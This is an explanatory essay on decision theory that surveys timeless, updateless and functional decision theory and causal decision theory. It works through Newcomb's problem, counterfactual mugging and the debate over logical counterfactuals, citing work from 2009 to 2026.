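A timeless agent needs a causal graph with a non-physical variable. Yudkowsky argued that we need such variables anyway. Suppose that one calculator on Mars and another on Venus are about to multiply 123 by 456, and that we have examined both down to the last transistor. By the usual rules for causal graphs, knowing everything that leads up to the two displays should make them independent. But if we hear that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, we can conclude that the one on Venus does too, even before light could travel between them. The graph therefore needs a variable for the product, with an arrow to each display.

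In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) makes the same argument with bets. Calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune are about to multiply 678 by 987, and we know only that the answer is 669,186 or 669,168, with equal probability. We might pay $1 for a ticket that wins $10 if the Mongolian calculator shows 669,186, or the same for a ticket that wins $10 if the Neptunian calculator shows 669,168. If the displays were independent, there would be a 25% chance of both happening, and a ticket that paid $100 in that case would be worth $25. But nobody who trusts the calculators would pay even 10 cents for it.

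Some readers disliked the talk of "Platonic" computations. One said the phrase had begun to sound like "phlogiston", the substance chemists once used to explain burning. Another wanted to relate the two physical processes directly, just as we can notice that two plants are alike without supposing an ideal plant exists. But to avoid the $100 bet, we still need something in the graph that connects the displays, whatever we think it is.

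TDT treats the agent's decision like the answer to the sum. The agent is carrying out a calculation whose result it doesn't know yet, and Omega's model of the agent gives the same result. The agent picks the action *A* with the highest value of

sum over outcomes *O* of P(if this computation yielded *A*, *O* would obtain) × the worth of *O*.

This closely resembles Gibbard and Harper's *U*. The main difference is in the "if" clause, where "this computation yielded *A*" replaces "*A* were done".

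The change does not make TDT an evidential theory. In the 2010 paper's variant of the smoking case, a gene causes both throat abscesses and a liking for chewing gum. Chewing gum, however, lowers the death rate from 99% to 89% among people with the gene and from 11% to 8% among people without it. A timeless agent chews gum, because changing the output of its calculation would not change its genes. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the closed box do depend on that output, because Omega computed it before filling the box.

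Nozick had challenged one-boxers to name a difference between these two kinds of case, and this is a good candidate. Yudkowsky adds a test that even a causal decision theorist can accept. Someone who could make an unbreakable resolution in advance would want to resolve to take one box, because the resolution would cause Omega to put in the million, but nobody would have a reason to resolve to avoid gum. The test shows only that the cases differ before Omega makes its forecast.

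Yudkowsky preferred his surgery because agents who use it end up with more money. He criticised philosophers for treating counterfactuals as "fixed givens", arguing that we can't observe them and can interpret them in whatever way produces a winning decision theory. This gives a standard for choosing a surgery, which Salamon's first post did not provide.

Two-boxers usually respond to the fact that one-boxers end up richer by saying that Omega has decided to reward irrationality. If a superintelligence paid people to believe that the sky is green, the payments would not make the belief rational. Yudkowsky answered by claiming only that TDT wins on problems where the payoff depends on the type of decision an agent makes and not on the particular algorithm that produces it. Paying people for a belief about the sky is outside that class, while Newcomb's problem is inside it, because Omega doesn't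 care why anyone takes one box. The restriction is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the two-boxer's point that Omega has already filled the boxes.

### Updateless decision theory

Dai treated the agent as a program that can read its own source code *S* and must choose an output *Y* for an input *X*, which contains all its memories and observations. He suggested treating the universe as another program that calls *S* at various points. The agent works out how the universe program would run if *S* returned each possible output on input *X*, and picks the output that leads to the run it prefers. It needs what Dai called a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to guess at consequences it can't deduce, and he said he did not know how to build one.

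His main example was counterfactual mugging, a puzzle of Vladimir Nesov's. Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100. On tails it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin has come up heads, and Omega asks for the money. In Dai's program the agent starts with $100, so if Omega predicts reliably the sums are:

- Paying: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050
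- Refusing: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $100 = $100

An agent that first updates on having seen heads considers only the heads half of the sum, where paying leaves it with nothing and refusing leaves it with $100, so it refuses. Dai's agent never sets the probability of tails to zero, so it pays. If Omega is equally accurate whichever policy the agent follows, paying is the better policy whenever that accuracy is above 50.5%. Yudkowsky had listed this puzzle among the problems he couldn't solve, and he acknowledged in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* that Nesov and Dai might have solved it.

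An updateless agent still takes evidence into account. In another of Dai's examples, the agent predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn with five red and five white. Its best policy is to give red a probability of 1/2 for the first ball, and 4/9 for the second if the first was red. Ordinary updating gives the same probabilities. The best policy differs from what updating would recommend when the agent's response to one observation affects what it gets in a case where it observes something else.

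This may be the hardest part of UDT to accept, because the person who pays the $100 knows that the coin came up heads and that they won't get the $10,000. The calculation shows that it is good to be someone who pays, much as the pre-scan surgery on Joe's brain shows that it is good to be a one-boxer. Someone who thought that Joe should still take both boxes will probably keep the $100 too.

### Joe's designer

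Salamon's outline reached UDT by another route. Suppose a designer wants Joe to win as much as possible. Salamon assumed that Joe's actions can affect the world, and so can his policy, meaning what he would have done in response to other inputs, but that the details of his wiring make no other difference. She called this the policy-equivalence assumption. It lets the designer put any computation inside Joe without making him do worse, so one good design is to have Joe run the calculation the designer would have used to choose his policy. Joe then follows the policy his creator would have picked, which is how Salamon described UDT. He takes one box in Newcomb's problem and pays in the counterfactual mugging.

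The argument works even if the designer is a causal decision theorist, like an entrant who submits a one-boxing program to the tournament. But the assumption can fail. Salamon gave the example of heat from computation. If the heat from Joe's thinking has effects as large as those of his actions, the designer may do better without a CSA. She thought this might be important in a far future where people had organised matter to compute near the physical limits of efficiency. She also noted that the assumption does not explain why anyone would build a CSA when a fixed list of responses would do equally well. Limited computing power is probably part of the reason, since a chess program that thinks during the game only has to handle the positions that come up.

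Dai had a very similar idea in the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He imagined two people who each design an AI. The AIs then meet in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma where neither can read the other's code. He expected the two people to want their AIs to defect, which would require adding an exception to TDT. To avoid this, he suggested the rule "do what my creator would want me to do". The AI would work out what its creator, given enough time and computing power, would have entered for each input in a giant table of responses. Another commenter called this "pass the buck" decision theory.

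The joke points to a real limitation, since Joe inherits his creator's counterfactuals. Dai conjectured that if the creator followed TDT, the rule would be equivalent to TDT. If the creator followed causal decision theory, the AI would take one box but defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Replying to a commenter, Dai also agreed that if a causal creator started coding after Omega had made its prediction, the AI would not pay in the counterfactual mugging. Thinking about design therefore explains how a two-boxer could build a one-boxer, but not which counterfactuals the creator should use.

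### The unwritten posts

Salamon ended her third post by promising to discuss when each type of agent would be useful, and in what sense of "useful", but she never continued the sequence. Her outline shows that she meant to work out which kinds of CSA would build which others, how evolution came to produce approximate CSAs like us, and what people are asking when they wonder what they "should" do in Newcomb's problem.

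TDT already had trouble with the question of who would build whom. A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* described a game in which you submit an AI to play the prisoner's dilemma against AIs that follow TDT. They have read your AI's code but can't tell whether they are facing it or one another, and both are equally likely. If you submit a causal decision theorist, they know it will defect. Cooperating gets them 5 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of 2.5, while defecting gets them 1. They cooperate, and your AI gets 6. An AI that followed TDT would have got 5, so even an agent that follows TDT would submit a causal decision theorist. Yudkowsky called it an interesting dilemma but said it could be excluded from the class of problems TDT was meant for, because the other AIs respond to how your AI decides and not only to what it does.

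Salamon's outline identified a related problem with games in which each player can see the other's policy. Suppose I have *n* possible policies, and your policy must specify whether you cooperate or defect in response to each. You then have 2ⁿ possible policies, which is always more than *n*. But my policy must also specify a response to each of yours, so I must have more policies than you, which is impossible. She wrote that two-player games would need some other formalism.

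Rayhawk added an item about the mathematics of TDT. An agent that chooses the output of an algorithm has to reason under uncertainty about logical questions, and he thought it would take some work to set this up without paradoxes. His "gimmick" for part of the problem started from the statistical idea of a prior belief about other probability tables.

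## Later work on which counterfactual to use

After 2009, Yudkowsky and his colleagues kept working on the timeless design, in which an agent sets the output of its own algorithm. The difficulty with this design is that a program can't return a different output while the program and its input stay the same. Surgery on Joe's hand or brain doesn't have this difficulty, because making his hand do something else or replacing the program in his head is strange but possible.

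### A program that always takes both boxes

Suppose that Joe runs this program:

```
def choose():
    options = ["one-box", "two-box"]
    for option in options:
        print("Considering", option)
    return "two-box"
```

Joe's program prints a message about each option and then returns "two-box". Anyone who can read it can prove that it always will, just as they can prove that 123 × 456 is 56,088. We could edit the last line, but that would make it a different program, and Omega's copy of the original would still return "two-box". A timeless agent wants to know what would happen if *this* program returned "one-box", both in Joe's head and in Omega's model of him. This is a logical counterfactual, similar to asking what would follow if 123 × 456 were 56,089.

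Goodman's butter example raised a milder version of the problem. Heating butter is at least possible, so we can use a causal graph to work out what the butter would do if heated. We have no similar method for `choose()`. If we suppose it returns "one-box", we can derive both that the closed box holds a million dollars and that it is empty.

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein started, as Salamon did, from the question of how to construct a world where a deterministic agent acts differently. They thought the agent should suppose that its algorithm has a different output, and they described two attempts to make this precise.

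The first attempt is a graph like Pearl's with a variable for the algorithm. To draw it, someone has to find every place where the algorithm is running, even if an opponent has written it in another programming language or disguised it. The graph also has to cover imperfect copies, such as an opponent who does what the agent does 80% of the time.

The second attempt replaces the graph with a search for proofs. The search starts with the best outcome and looks for an option such that ordinary arithmetic can prove that if the program returns this option, the outcome follows. If it finds none, it moves to the next-best outcome. No real computer could always tell whether such a proof exists, but Soares and Fallenstein meant the search to define the best choice, not to be a practical method.

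For Joe's program, the best outcome is $1,001,000. Arithmetic proves that `choose()` does not return "one-box". As with the butter, a false "if" clause makes any conditional true, so arithmetic also proves that *if* `choose()` returns "one-box", Joe gets $1,001,000. The search therefore recommends one-boxing because of a payoff Joe could only get by taking both boxes. It would have recommended burning the boxes if that option had been listed first. In Soares and Fallenstein's own example, "High", "Med" and "Low" are worth 3, 2 and 1, and the program always returns "Low", but the search may pick "Med".

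The problem disappears if the agent's own program is the search. Suppose there were a proof in arithmetic that the search will not return some option. The search would then find a proof that this option leads to the best outcome, and could return it, which would contradict the first proof. So if arithmetic is consistent, the first proof can't exist. But this solution only works for agents that choose in exactly this way, in environments where the necessary proofs exist. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that nobody had a satisfactory theory of logical counterfactuals, and they weren't certain that one was possible.

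### Functional decision theory

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares proposed a successor to timeless decision theory (TDT) without a full account of the counterfactuals it needs. An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) asks which output of its decision function would have the best results. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems "subjunctively depend" on a function if both compute it. An agent in a prisoner's dilemma with a psychological twin therefore imagines the twin cooperating when it imagines itself cooperating.

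This rules out altered worlds where two correct computations of the same function disagree, but leaves open what else changes. For example, it doesn't settle whether a program that differs from `choose()` only in its printed message would also return "one-box" if `choose()` did. According to Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Yudkowsky and Soares themselves called this gap "the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT".

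Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and he published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He pointed out that when mathematicians suppose something impossible, such as a largest prime number, they do it to derive a contradiction, and they accept whatever follows on the way. An agent who reasoned like that about its own output could conclude anything. He also asked whether we can suppose that FDT gives a different answer in one problem while keeping its answers in other problems the same. If we can't, the agent may choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

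Kocurek, who prefers CDT, thinks most agents can avoid the difficulty. "If the mayor were taller" can be about the woman who is now mayor, or about a town that elected someone else. Similarly, "if Joe's algorithm returned 'one-box'" can mean that `choose()` itself returned "one-box", which is impossible, or that Joe had a different algorithm that returned it, which is possible. Kocurek argues that the second reading is enough to get one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking case. It also suits people better, since they rarely know what algorithm they use. The first reading matters for an agent that is certain of its own code and would remain certain of it whatever the code returned. An AI that can read its source code might be such an agent.

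The second reading may not be enough to handle the twin case, which Kocurek does not discuss. In a world where I have a different algorithm, my twin could still have the old one, and then my cooperating would not make her cooperate. Something besides this reading has to ensure that the two algorithms change together.

Kocurek suggests that agents who do need the impossible reading reinterpret their own words. They can suppose that a contradiction is true by imagining that "not" means something else, while we still use ordinary logic and probability to describe them. This answers another of Schwarz's worries, that probabilities would stop adding up. But Kocurek admits that only some reinterpretations are reasonable and that context decides which, so we still have a choice to make, now of an interpretation rather than of a surgery as in Salamon's post.

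### Blaming the source code

Two other proposals, both from LessWrong, also avoid impossible worlds. In one thought experiment, a robot reads its source code, takes action X, and later confirms that the code could only have returned X, but it still feels that it could have taken Y.

One proposal is that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken action Y. Before it acted, the robot didn't know what it would do, so it could ask what would follow from each action. Once it knows, the question has no content. This proposal is simple, but it makes the robot's choice hard for anyone else to criticise, because an observer who has already run the code can't ask the question either. Another problem is that a robot that becomes sure of its action too early can prove that any other action leads to disaster, and so does what it was already sure of doing.

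The other proposal is that if the robot had taken Y, its programmers would have written different source code, and the robot would have read that code instead. This involves no contradiction, but the past has to change, as it does when Salamon alters Joe's brain before the scan.

A critic asked how much of the past has to change. Suppose a robot has learned from long experience that going left yields 10 and going right yields 5. Worlds where its programmers built something that goes right despite this experience may be odd in other ways, and in some of them going right might yield 100. The robot could then go right because of what that would yield in those worlds. The proposal's defender replied that it is at least as odd to imagine the same optimising program choosing the worse option. That seems true, but the defender later said the proposal worked less well than it had first seemed.

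### Who gets richer

Yudkowsky held that the right counterfactuals are the ones whose users end up with more. Chris Leong, another LessWrong writer, argued in *The Nature of Counterfactuals* that any such standard is circular. For example, the reason not to believe that publishing a post would make the world explode is presumably that agents with beliefs like that would do badly. But working out how they would do means imagining them in various possible worlds, which requires a view about which worlds to include. An agent with a different view would run the same test and approve of its own counterfactuals. Leong didn't think this circularity was fatal, since all justification may be circular in the end, but he admitted that he could not get from there to an actual theory. In *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals*, he explained that he had not known how to navigate a circular theory of knowledge.

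The dispute between Schwarz and the defenders of FDT bears Leong out. Schwarz uses a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Someone who follows FDT takes one box even when she can see the million dollars, because if FDT recommended taking both, the predictor would probably have left that box empty. If the predictor is right 99% of the time about each kind of chooser, the results are:

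| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Those who find the million | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Those who find an empty box | $0 | $1,000 |
| Average over everyone | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Two-boxers do better in each of the first two rows. They do much worse in the third because most two-boxers are in the second row and most one-boxers are in the first. Both sides can accept these numbers, but Schwarz thinks we should compare people who face the same choice, however they came to face it, while Yudkowsky and Soares compare averages. Schwarz concedes that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average, and that he can't prove his own test is the right one.

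Schwarz also makes the two-boxer's usual point that a situation can reward irrational people, as when a blackmailer avoids a man known to be spiteful enough to ruin himself. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that someone could set up a situation to reward any rule, including choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet. But we know the alphabetical rule is bad because it does badly almost everywhere else. They argue that nobody has shown this about FDT, so saying that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality assumes what the two-boxer has to prove.

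This is a good reply to anyone who uses the phrase as an argument by itself, but it doesn't show that the average is the right thing to measure. Schwarz also has a case where even the average is in doubt. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He thinks his father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. A causal decision theorist would have no children and be happier. One commenter answered that FDT still comes out ahead because it makes the man more likely to exist, but this counts people who were never born among the losers.

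There are also games where a better predictor does worse. Soares and Fallenstein describe one in which a human and an updateless agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the total is 10 or less, each gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human writes 9 because he knows that the agent can predict him. The agent predicts this and writes 1.

### Two-boxers and determinism

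Salamon began with determinism, which defenders of CDT have recently had to deal with too. As Schwarz explains in *Decision-making under determinism*, a causal decision theorist wants to hold fixed both the past and the laws of nature, since we can influence neither, but under determinism the two together allow only one choice.

Gallow illustrates the drawback with a bet adapted from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. In it, you are certain that the laws of nature are deterministic and that no violation of them (a "miracle") ever occurs.

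| | No miracle | A miracle |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $10 | $0 |
| Bet B | $1 | $11 |

Suppose bet A pays $10 if the laws of nature are never broken and nothing if they are, while bet B pays $1 if they are never broken and $11 if they are. You should obviously take A. But causal decision theory (CDT) favours B if it uses Lewis's counterfactuals, in which a small miracle makes room for the different choice. If you take A and get $10, you would have got $11 by taking B, because there would have been a miracle. If you take B and get $1, you would have got nothing by taking A, for the same reason. We can avoid this by letting the distant past differ instead of the laws, but then a bet on the initial state of the universe, with the same payoffs, causes the same problem.

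Adam Elga generalised the problem in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*. Causal decision theorists want to say that someone who is confident of a deterministic theory, and only wants to speak the truth, should affirm it, and also that people should take two boxes. Elga proved that no theory can give both answers if it evaluates each act by supposing that the agent performs it and working out what to expect. Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, replied that the proof depends on an assumption about which kind of supposition causal decision theorists must use in the two problems, and that they can work around it.

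Others keep CDT and change the counterfactuals. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, by Timothy Luke Williamson and Alexander Sandgren, ties the truth of certain counterfactuals to facts about the actual world, so that a causal decision theorist can bet sensibly on the laws. Gallow evaluates counterfactuals with causal models. In a model containing only your bet and whether there is a miracle, your bet doesn't affect whether there is a miracle, so there would still have been none if you had bet differently. Similarly, in a model containing only your bet and the initial state of the universe, the initial state would have been the same. No model can contain the bet, the miracle and the initial state together, because the laws and the initial state fix the bet. So Gallow accepts that the laws would have held, and that the initial state would have been the same, but not that both would have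 been true together.

In *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* (2023), Schwarz raised eleven objections to Gallow's account. One is that it can imply you should accept a bet on the laws and a separate bet on the initial state, without settling whether you should accept a single bet that combines them. This seems a serious problem for a theory of choice, since we can often package several bets as one.

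Schwarz is a firm two-boxer, but in *Why would you do that?* (2019) he admitted to another worry, unrelated to determinism. His example is someone who is afraid of heights and sensibly stays away from a cliff edge. If they would have gone there because they weren't afraid, going might have been pleasant, and CDT could wrongly favour it. If they would have gone in spite of their fear, through some glitch in the brain, they would presumably have turned straight round and seen a doctor, and that isn't what we want to know about either. Gallow suggested in the comments that we hold certain things fixed when we suppose an act, including that people act for reasons that go on motivating them. Schwarz asked what we should suppose about someone who has no reason at all to approach the cliff. So even someone who is sure that act-only surgery is the right kind still has to choose among several versions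 of it.

In *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, Fernandes says that we use some counterfactuals to work out what we can control and others to reason from evidence. She thinks we should stop expecting one relation to serve both purposes, and that this expectation causes problems for accounts like Lewis's. A two-boxer would welcome this view, but a one-boxer can still ask why control should be limited to causation when the predictor has a copy of the chooser's program.

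### Newcomb's problem in 2026

Researchers still have not agreed on a theory of logical counterfactuals, and some of the people who first needed them have become less confident. Wei Dai wrote on LessWrong in 2023 that he was not sure UDT was on the right track. Researchers who build learning agents have also taken up the problem. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes both causal and evidential agents as failing to capture the causal structure of Newcomb's problem.

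The statistician Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, reports that there is still no consensus. He thinks one reason is that people claim a theory performs well without saying how they measure performance, and he gives examples from both sides. He measures a theory by how well a population would do if someone enforced the theory on everyone in it, for instance through education. He shows that, under certain assumptions, the best theory by this measure is what he calls personal decision theory, in which agents maximise their own estimate of what they personally would get.

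Judging a theory by the result of enforcing it is more explicit than appealing to who gets rich. But in Newcomb's problem that result depends on whether the theory is enforced before or after the predictor examines people, just as the result of altering Joe's brain depends on when someone alters it.
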